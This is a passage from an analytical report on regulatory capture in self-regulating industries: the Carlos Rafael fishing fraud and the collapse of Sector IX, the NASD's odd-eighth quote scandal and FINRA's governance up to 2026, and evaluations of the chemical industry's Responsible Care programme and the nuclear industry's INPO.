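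The evidence of capture is strongest for the 15 months between the arrest and Rafael's removal. The sector knew of the charges and had the power to act, but left him in charge. For the earlier years, NMFS did not establish what his daughter or the other directors knew. Inexperience, reluctance to damage the port, or loyalty to its biggest owner could explain the sector's conduct after May 2017, but the public record does not show which.

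### Why the fraud lasted

Rafael's size weakened the incentive to watch one another that joint responsibility should have given members. Suppose ten members hold equal quotas and one lands 100 tonnes too much. If NMFS finds out, it deducts 100 tonnes the next year, and if the sector spreads the loss by quota share, the other nine lose 90 tonnes, so they have good reason to watch him. If he instead holds 80% of the quota, the others lose only 20 tonnes between them, and to stop him they would have to confront the man who runs the board.

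Fishermen outside the sector had more reason to want him punished, but they could not vote in it. When NMFS provisionally approved Sector IX's plan in April 2017, the objectors included an association of Maine fishing businesses, another sector, and the Portland Fish Exchange.

Rafael's control of the dealer was a separate problem from his dominance of the sector. If he had sold to an independent buyer, each false report would have needed an accomplice outside his company. The NOAA investigators thought that having both a large fleet and a dealership allowed him to "launder the misreported fish". When the programme began in 2010, dockside monitors provided another check by watching boats unload, but Shelley and colleagues note that this monitoring ended after a couple of years.

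Little independent information came from the boats, either. In June 2019 observers or monitors covered only 15% of trips, according to the NOAA Office of Law Enforcement. The risk to a cheating captain is lower than that percentage suggests, because he always knows whether an observer is aboard and can report honestly on those trips and falsify the rest. To catch him, someone has to compare his observed and unobserved trips, and the investigators found that nobody did this systematically. Sector managers and NMFS staff checked whether vessel and dealer reports matched, but did not audit whether the vessel reports were true.

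Other boats exploited the same gap without Rafael's advantages. The investigators describe vessels that fished for cod in the Gulf of Maine for several days, briefly entered the Georges Bank area, and reported catching most of the cod there to save scarce or expensive quota. The US Coast Guard estimated that boats might have misreported as much as 2.5 million pounds of regulated stocks between 2011 and 2015. If the total was that high, the fish in Rafael's guilty plea made up less than a third of it. Self-reported catches would have remained unreliable even if breaking up his fleet had ended the worst case.

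The government was slow at every stage. Rafael had a long history of violations in the groundfish and scallop fisheries, but regulators gave him fines that Shelley and colleagues consider weak and did not suspend his permits. One fisherman quoted in Fishermen's Voice's *Codfather Case Studied by Law Enforcement* said that his community had told the council what was happening. Four weeks after the guilty plea, NMFS provisionally approved the sector's plan for another two years and said it was waiting for the sentencing in case new facts emerged. In late September the council voted 13 to 1, with two abstentions, to ask for immediate enforcement (Saving Seafood, 2017), and NMFS acted eight weeks later.

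Part of this weakness predates the sectors. In 2006 federal agents raided a fish auction in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and the political reaction led to an inquiry by the Commerce Department's Inspector General, who found significant problems in NOAA's enforcement. The secretary of commerce then reduced or forgave sanctions in 27 of 93 cases reviewed, 23 of them from New England. Enforcement cases in the region fell from 120 in 2008 to 9 in 2010, the year the council put nearly the whole fleet into sectors that were supposed to police themselves.

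Shelley and colleagues mainly blame the system's design. In their account, Rafael was a career criminal who would have caused trouble under any system, but the council and NMFS "assumed but did not ensure" that sectors would enforce their own rules, set no effective limit on how much quota one owner could accumulate, and relied on inadequate monitoring. The Foundation had promoted sectors, and Shelley and colleagues call its earlier hopes naive, which makes their criticism more credible. However, they could not observe much of the enforcement they judged, because NOAA's enforcement staff declined interviews and sectors' annual reports were not readily available to the public.

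### Who paid for the closure

Withdrawing approval is a blunt penalty. The Maritime Executive's *NOAA Shuts Down 22 Fishing Boats over "Codfather" Scandal* (2017) reported that it stopped 22 active vessels and affected 85 fishermen. NMFS had accused few of those fishermen of wrongdoing, and Rafael had already begun a 46-month prison sentence. Crew members told the council that the agency was hurting the people it should protect. The severity of the penalty may also help explain why NMFS hesitated to use it.

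Penalties aimed at Rafael himself were hard to impose. Prosecutors wanted him to forfeit all 13 vessels and their permits, worth $27 million to $28 million, but the judge ruled that this would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine and ordered a much smaller forfeiture. NMFS then said it would revoke all his permits, but after private negotiations it settled for about $3 million, the surrender of his dealer permit and his permanent exit from federal fisheries. It let him sell the fleet, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. His captains received brief licence suspensions.

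*New Charges Against Carlos Rafael Include One Count Against Sector IX* (Sackton, 2018) reported that NOAA also charged the sector as a whole, seeking $140,000 from all its members over a false report of yellowtail flounder landings in 2011. By spring 2018, most members had left. National Fisherman counted 55 vessels that had moved out, mostly to neighbouring Sector VII, and five that remained. Saving Seafood reported that three Sector IX directors were to join Sector VII's board. NMFS allowed what was left of Sector IX to resume operations in July 2018, and the sector disbanded the following year.

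### Stricter rules on Cape Cod and in the Pacific

One of the two original Cape Cod sectors still operates, and its rules keep the enforcement committee further from the board. The GB Cod Fixed Gear Sector's *Fishing Year 2025 & 2026 Operations Plan and Agreement* (2025), a draft contract among permit holders, provides for a five-member Infractions Committee whose members may not sit on the board. If any member asks for an investigation, the manager must request one. The committee assigns no more than half its members to investigate, rotates those assignments, and decides by majority vote. Only the manager knows whose boat is under investigation.

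These rules would have made it harder for the board of Sector IX to ignore a complaint, but they depend on an honest manager. The manager presents the evidence and is the only person who knows the accused member's name, and in Sector IX the manager was Rafael's daughter. Hiding the name would also have done little in a sector where one man owned much of the active fleet. The committee has no public member, because everyone on it fishes under the same agreement. The board sets dues and per-pound fees on fish to pay the manager's salary, so a member who lands far more than the rest could become hard to offend.

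The evidence for better results is limited. Shelley and colleagues say that, in their experience, the first two Cape Cod sectors fulfilled much of the early promise of stewardship and self-government. Small-scale fishermen who had asked for the arrangement started those sectors, so the results may be due as much to the members as to the committees. The researchers found no public information to verify other sector managers' claims that they ran effective compliance programmes.

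The Pacific coast groundfish fishery relies less on self-reporting. Monitoring covers every trip, and the industry pays for it. Shelley and colleagues found that participants generally support the system and that it gives enforcement officers high-quality data. This is evidence that fishermen can accept full monitoring, but it does not measure how much cheating has been prevented.

### Monitoring since Rafael

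In September 2020 the New England council adopted Amendment 23 to its groundfish plan, which required monitoring on all sector trips instead of only some. Writing before NMFS had approved the change, Shelley and colleagues expected it to improve compliance and the estimates of fish stocks. They wanted Congress to keep reimbursing the industry at first and then shift the cost to boat owners over three years.

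Cameras can do some of the monitoring. By June 2019, 20 vessels were fishing with cameras on every trip. The NOAA investigators estimated that an installed system cost about $12,500, so equipping all 22 active boats in Sector IX would have cost about $275,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the value of Rafael's misreported fish. Reviewing the footage would have cost extra. The Cape Cod sector's plan for 2025 and 2026 authorises NMFS to share trip data with the sector's camera contractors.

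Even with full coverage, enforcement depends on what the monitor records. A former observer who worked in 2016 and 2017 said captains offered a choice between one short tow with an early return and a full day's fishing if the observer looked the other way. Sectors also retain a role in disciplining their members. The plan of Northeast Fishery Sector XII (2025) includes an enforcement committee and a schedule of liquidated damages, sums that members agree in advance to pay for a breach.

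Amendment 23 did not restore dockside monitoring, although the NOAA investigators had recommended it. Someone outside the company could detect a false dealer report by comparing it with an accurate record made at sea, even if the same person owned the boat and the dealership.

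## Securities brokers, from the NASD to FINRA

Almost any American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), much as New England groundfish boats in practice had to join a sector. From 1939 the main SRO was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), whose successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a model for some proposals to police AI developers. Unlike a fishing sector, both bodies have had professional investigators and a specialised government overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The NASD still failed as a regulator in the 1990s, and the SEC concluded that the dealers the NASD was supposed to police had gained undue influence over its disciplinary process.

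### How the supervision works

A brokerage firm must supervise its staff. The SRO writes rules of conduct for firms and their staff, examines the firms, and brings disciplinary cases against those who break them. The SEC approves the SRO's rules, hears appeals of its penalties, and inspects the SRO.

A recent rule shows how FINRA, the SEC and brokerage firms divide the work of regulation. Brokers must tell their employers in writing before they take paid work elsewhere, because a broker with a side business may sell customers something the firm has never checked. FINRA drafted a narrower version of this requirement, focused on investment-related activities. The SEC approved it on 15 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule* (2026), and firms will have to enforce it on their own staff.

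### The missing odd eighths

The NASD also owned the Nasdaq market, where dealers competed to trade with customers. Each dealer posted a bid, the price at which it would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the spread, is a cost to customers and income to dealers. In the early 1990s these prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

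Suppose the best bid for a share is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.25. A dealer who wants more business can bid $20.125, an odd eighth, and the spread falls to 12.5 cents. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, quotes are all multiples of 25 cents, and the spread cannot fall below that amount. A customer who buys 1,000 shares and sells them again at unchanged quotes then loses $250 instead of $125.

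Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple Computer. The amount of trading and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain this, and Christie and Schultz could not rule out implicit collusion among the dealers.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco Systems and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May. Average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50%, close to the size of a move from 25 cents to 12.5 cents. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day.

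*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that preference trading and the economic characteristics of each stock account for the missing quotes without collusion. In preference trading, many brokers sent their orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price anywhere on Nasdaq, so a dealer who improved his own quote won few extra orders. This helps to explain why dealers had little reason to narrow spreads. It does not easily explain why they changed their habit within a day, since brokers had not suddenly rerouted their orders. However, the change does not prove collusion, because dealers who had never colluded might also have changed their quotes because they disliked the publicity.

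### How dealers influenced discipline

The SEC opened an investigation after the newspaper reports and settled with the NASD on 8 August 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* called the settlement the agency's harshest action ever against a stock exchange. Because the NASD settled, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, no court tested the findings.

In its report, the SEC found that the NASD had been aware of the pricing convention since 1990, four years before the economists published. It criticised the association's "failure to investigate and pursue aggressively clear indications of possible violations". The SEC believed the dealers' undue influence over the association's regulatory affairs had made the harm worse.

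The clearest sign of that influence was whom the NASD chose to discipline. Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System automatically filled small orders at the dealers' posted prices. Some professional traders used it to trade against dealers who were slow to update their quotes, which cost the dealers money. The NASD had the power to pursue cases over this trading and also cases against dealers who broke the firm quote rule by refusing to trade at their posted prices. The SEC found that it had concentrated its enforcement on the traders and been lax with the dealers.

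An appendix to the SEC's report adds that the NASD had not properly enforced its rules on when dealers could stop quoting a stock, or a rule meant to stop municipal bond firms from winning business through political donations. The SEC was also concerned about the authority of the district business conduct committees, the local panels of industry members that handled enforcement for the NASD, and about the NASD's handling of contested elections.

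One of the NASD's rules, the excess spread rule, probably discouraged competition. It limited each dealer's spread to a multiple of the narrowest spreads that other dealers were quoting in the same stock. The rule was supposed to protect customers from very wide spreads, but a dealer who narrowed his spread could force his competitors to narrow theirs, which gave them a reason to discourage him from doing so.

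The NASD's conduct is stronger evidence of capture than anything in the fishery councils' record. The NASD knew of the problem and had the staff and powers to act. It enforced rules more vigorously against the dealers' opponents than against the dealers, and the SEC linked this to the dealers' influence. A shortage of money would explain why it brought too few cases, but not why those cases tended to serve the dealers' interests.

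The SEC oversaw the NASD and could have stepped in at any time, but the pattern became public only because two outside economists studied a set of price data.

### Separating the regulator from the market

In the settlement, the NASD accepted 14 undertakings. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), one required substantial representation of the public and other outsiders in the NASD's governance. Another protected an internal audit office that reported to a committee with a majority from outside the industry. The NASD also agreed to spend an extra $100 million on regulation over five years instead of paying a fine, as the SEC told Congress in its annual report.

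The NASD put its regulatory staff and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries in 1996 but still owned both. For 2002 and 2003, Nasdaq paid the regulatory subsidiary more than $138 million to police its market. In February 2005 the SEC published another critical report, this time on the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq. In 2006, ten years after the scandal, the NASD gave up Nasdaq altogether.

FINRA was formed on 30 July 2007, when the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange combined their regulation of member firms. The SEC (2009) recorded that the new board was designed to balance public and industry representation. Congress had gone further with auditors in 2002, replacing peer review with a board under the SEC. FINRA no longer owned the market its members traded on, but it still depended on them for fees and some of its governors.

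### FINRA's design in 2026

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. Under FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), ten seats are for the industry, one is for the chief executive, and the remaining 11 to 14 are for public governors. On the smallest board, public governors therefore hold exactly half the seats, one more than the industry. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large ones. The board appoints everyone else from candidates put forward by its nominating committee, so the public governors are chosen by a board on which the industry has a large minority.

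People also move between the regulators and the firms. The four new governors FINRA announced in January 2026 included a former chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Dan Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner who is now the chief legal officer of Robinhood Markets, the parent of an online brokerage.

Industry fees pay for most of FINRA's work (The Daily Upside, *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*). A firm that stops paying must give up its business with the public, so a single large member has less leverage over FINRA than Carlos Rafael had over his fishing sector. Fines could create the opposite problem, because a regulator that depends on them has a reason to impose too many. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it may spend them (FINRA, 2026).

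FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year, and its Rule 8210 lets staff demand documents and sworn testimony from firms and brokers. It also has access to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of trading that it runs jointly with the exchanges. It can impose fines and suspensions, expel firms and bar people from the industry.

BrokerCheck, a free public database run by FINRA, shows a broker's history of disputes and discipline. It leaves out matters that FINRA's staff closed with a private warning, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of detected breaches that end in a penalty.

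The SEC can reject FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. This government check on FINRA is strong on paper, but it may now rest with a single commissioner. In October 2026, the SEC changed its quorum requirements so that one commissioner can decide enforcement and regulatory matters, as Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Changes Quorum Requirements As Peirce Exits*.

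### Advisers who offend again

The largest study of misconduct among American brokers, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), uses BrokerCheck records for everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. The data contain about 8 million yearly observations of about 1.2 million people, roughly half of whom had left the industry by the end of that period. The records include customer disputes and disciplinary events.

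About 7% of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues calculated in an earlier version of their paper that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Firms punish misconduct, but other firms weaken the punishment by hiring some of the offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after an offence, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Out of 100 offenders, about 50 kept their jobs and 22 found new ones, so perhaps 72 were still in the industry a year later.

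The firms that hired past offenders tended to have worse records. Egan and colleagues found misconduct concentrated at firms that serve ordinary retail customers, and in counties with less education, more elderly people and higher incomes. They suggest that some firms specialise in customers who know little about finance, while others use a clean record to attract better-informed ones. If so, publishing advisers' records does the least for the customers who most need the information, because they don't look it up.

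These numbers are awkward for FINRA, which has the power to bar repeat offenders, but they do not measure its leniency. The database includes only misconduct that someone complained about or detected, so a stricter regulator would push the figures up. Some offences may have been too minor to justify ending a career. No similar set of American brokers worked under a government regulator alone, so there is no comparison group, and the data stop in 2015. Researchers could do this work only because the records were public.

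A better test of FINRA would look only at people it had already punished, and a study by the research firm Alpha Architect comes closer to this. About 30% of brokers sanctioned by FINRA remained active in the industry within two years, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*, and firms that hired them had a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than firms that did not. But a broker who returns after a short suspension has served the penalty FINRA chose, so the 30% figure is evidence against FINRA only if the penalties were too light.

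### Too close to the industry, or answerable to nobody

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, accuses FINRA of being too close to the firms it regulates. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, makes a similar charge. In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann, then PIABA's president, and Edwards, a law professor, argue that FINRA calls itself independent but has a governance structure that lets the industry exert substantial control. PIABA's members earn their living from claims against brokers, so they are not neutral. Still, they do not want to abolish FINRA. PIABA's *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA’s Systematic Problems* (2026) calls FINRA worth fixing but argues that it has had decades to correct its failures in protecting investors and that only Congress can now make it do so.

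Hester Peirce made nearly the opposite complaint before she became an SEC commissioner. She argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator. In her view, it has considerable government-backed power over firms, their employees and investors, but a board with so many outsiders does not answer to the industry, and a private body escapes many of the controls that apply to a government agency. In *Reforming FINRA*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) agrees that FINRA is largely unaccountable to the industry or the public, and adds that it lacks the due process and transparency normally expected of a regulator.

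Peirce is right that FINRA is far from a club of brokers judging one another, but her argument treats "the industry" as a single group. Small firms may have almost no say over FINRA while the largest are heard on everything. Both complaints would then be true, for different members.

FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to a count by the law firm CSG Law reported in The Daily Upside. Actions against small firms, those with up to 150 representatives, nonetheless rose by 27% to 103. This fits the small firms' belief that FINRA treats them more harshly, but it is weak evidence, since small firms make up most of the membership and nobody has shown how often firms of each size break the rules. Egan and colleagues found high rates of misconduct at some of the largest firms, so size alone is unlikely to be a sign of good conduct.

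### The constitutional challenges

Firms facing discipline have also challenged FINRA's legal basis. They mainly argue that the Constitution gives the government the power to enforce federal law, so a private body may assist only if a government agency has the final say. In November 2024, three federal appeals judges blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities. Expulsion would have shut Alpine out of the business, and the court held that the SEC had to review the decision first, The Daily Upside reported.

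The ruling came at a preliminary stage, concerned only expulsion, and left FINRA free to continue its case against the firm. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. Other questions remain open, including whether the officials who hear FINRA's cases must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes for federal officers. Some brokers also claim a right to a jury, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that gave this right to people the SEC seeks to fine for fraud.

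To show that it does not exercise government power unsupervised, FINRA has to stress how closely the SEC controls it. But closer control makes it easier to argue that FINRA is part of the government and must give defendants the protections that government agencies owe them. More SEC review would answer the objection about supervision and strengthen the backstop, but it would also slow the removal of dishonest firms, which could keep dealing with customers in the meantime.

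### Looser rules and a new board

Since 2025 FINRA has been reviewing its practices under a programme called FINRA Forward. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, told an industry conference in 2026 that FINRA had cut requests for firms' daily trading records by 50%, and requests for detailed data on who traded a given security by 70%. Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'* (2026) presents these figures as progress in reducing the burden on firms. The cuts may do only that if FINRA now gets the same information elsewhere, but requesting less data could also lead it to miss more problems.

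On 30 June 2026 FINRA published an outside review of its enforcement, conducted by Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. Under their 24 recommendations, staff would consult a firm before sending it a formal demand for information, senior officials would have to approve such demands, and a neutral decision-maker would hear objections to them. FINRA would also face time limits on investigating some violations more than five years old. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* says the changes would address many of member firms' longstanding complaints.

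Fairer procedures are not capture, and a firm should be able to contest an excessive demand. But some of these proposals would have helped the dealers of the early 1990s, whose pricing convention went unpunished for years. A time limit lets those who conceal a breach for long enough escape punishment, unless the limit runs from the date of discovery.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, one of FINRA's sources of information, and pay for it with money from Congress, because 29 SROs had found it difficult to administer together. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that annual costs had reached nearly $250 million before recent cuts. Regulators would keep access to the data, and the SEC would no longer depend on the SROs to maintain the trail.

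Some members of Congress want to go much further and transfer FINRA's rulemaking, examinations and enforcement to the SEC through the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act. The Daily Upside reported doubts that the SEC could handle the work, since hundreds of its employees left in 2025 and taxpayers do not fund FINRA. One supporter in the industry said firms would prefer the SEC because it has fewer rules. Abolishing FINRA could therefore give the industry lighter supervision.

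Bureaucracy Times, a little-known news site, reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a new board structure of 13 to 20 members, in which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

FINRA argues that the danger of capture has passed. It no longer owns Nasdaq, its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and it says its members take no part in judging cases. It also expects industry governors to bring expertise to the board and represent a wider range of firms. The separation from Nasdaq gives the argument some force, because the NASD's worst conflict in 1996 came from regulating dealers while owning their market. But the SEC also blamed the dealers' influence over discipline,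 which did not depend only on who owned Nasdaq.

The audit committee would keep its public majority. The nominating committee could have an industry majority. This may matter more than the balance of the board itself, because the nominating committee chooses the candidates for the public seats. FINRA has applied separately to be released from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board and committees.

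## Chemical makers and nuclear operators after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

Chemical makers and nuclear utilities each set up self-regulatory bodies after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of all the others. No law required them to do so, whereas American brokers must join FINRA to deal with the public.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives a death toll of between 3,000 and 10,000. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1989 with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. INPO has the better reputation, but Responsible Care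 has been easier to study, because the government publishes the toxic emissions of individual chemical plants and many chemical makers never joined, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

### How Responsible Care worked

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 member firms in the late 1990s. It had good reason to worry about the industry's image. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

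The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices for firms to have in place, but did not specify what results firms had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association's board, made up of chemical executives, had a policy of expelling firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

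The public had little say in the programme. Its Public Advisory Panel ended in 2000 and the panel's successor ended in 2006, according to *Environmental Ethics*, an undated web page by a critic who favours government regulation.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO, which has a board of utility executives and a professional staff in Atlanta. Joseph Rees studied INPO's first decade or so in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, also describes INPO's methods.

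Roughly every two years, INPO sends about 20 people to each plant, some of them INPO staff and others peers, who normally work at other utilities' plants. Over about two weeks, they watch crews at work, interview employees and observe how control-room operators handle simulated emergencies.

The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO then briefs the utility's chief executive. It also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The reports and grades are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's federal regulator, to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them under freedom of information law. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades its members fairly.

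Once a year, INPO's president shows the grades to a closed meeting of the utilities' chief executives, naming each company. In Rees's account, this is deeply uncomfortable for those with the lowest grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, also considers the grades when it sets premiums, and it requires its policyholders to belong to INPO.

INPO can also give its assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote. The NRC then carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

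| Design question | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | Chemical company executives | Utility executives on the board, with staff and visiting peers as evaluators |
| Who pays for it? | Member companies | Member utilities |
| What can it see? | Each firm's assessment of itself | Plants, records and staff, during visits |
| What can it impose? | Peer pressure, and expulsion, which it never used | Poor grades in front of peers, dearer insurance, disclosure to the NRC |
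| What does it publish? | Progress reports that rest on members' own assessments | Neither grades nor evaluation reports |
| Who can overrule or replace it? | No public authority supervises the programme | The NRC can inspect or shut a plant whatever INPO concludes |

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using the Toxic Release Inventory, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected factories' reports of their toxic emissions since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did in 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. The other firms served as the comparison group.

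Pounds of emissions are a poor guide to harm, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in each year, and scored each plant by the difference:

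relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

On this measure, a firm improves only if its plants get cleaner faster than similar plants elsewhere.

Firms that polluted heavily for their sector and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of annual improvement, which was about 0.4.

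Firms that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways missing from the data. King and Lenox therefore ran a second test that removed lasting differences between firms and relied on those that joined or left during the period. Members still did slightly worse, but the result was no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because few firms joined or left.

Members also did worse than non-members in a comparison that included the years before the programme. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. The programme may have led campaigners and others to focus on the firms outside it. King and Lenox also mention that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members'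 slower improvement does not mean that their emissions were rising.

In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised this study for not dealing adequately with firms' choice to join. They also doubted its data on plant size, which relied partly on a production ratio that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

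Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that makes a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but does not directly affect the plant being studied. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to do this work anyway, so meeting the programme's pollution code costs it less, and it becomes more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, although the pressure in New Jersey gave Dow no direct reason to change anything there. If plants that enter for such reasons pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause. The method fails if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. Single-plant firms have no sister plants, so for a sample that included such firms, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before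 Responsible Care existed.

The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme, and raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, by 15.1%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

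The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution intensity, and only in some of its tests. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox.

King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a firm less careful by acting as a kind of insurance when outsiders cannot easily tell how members perform. After an accident, a company can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Meanwhile, it faces less pressure to spend money on pollution control.

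Judging by emissions alone, Responsible Care looks weak rather than captured, since it never punished anyone and so did not single out favoured members to spare. It would be a case of capture if the industry had kept it weak to avoid stricter rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that Givel made roughly this argument from previously confidential association documents and called the programme a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

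### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Bhopal was an accident, so accident rates may be a better test than emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and reached a much more favourable result. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

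Raw figures in slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. These figures count only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The favourable result therefore depends on the correction for firms' choice to join. It implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at plants that never joined. Members did run more hazardous plants, but that is a large difference to attribute to unobserved risk.

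The result is also statistically fragile. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents is not significant even at that level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

Responsible Care may still have done more to improve safety than to reduce pollution. Accidents cost a company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them by paying attention. The programme encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the annual report and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and a firm may gain nothing from reducing a legal pollutant.

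### What outside auditors changed

By 2002 the association was already redesigning the programme. When Lenox presented further research that year, the reply reported in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) was that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that from 2005 accredited auditing firms had to inspect each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but they do not set a limit on its emissions.

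King was optimistic about the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Studies of the results have been less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical firms before and after certification became mandatory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

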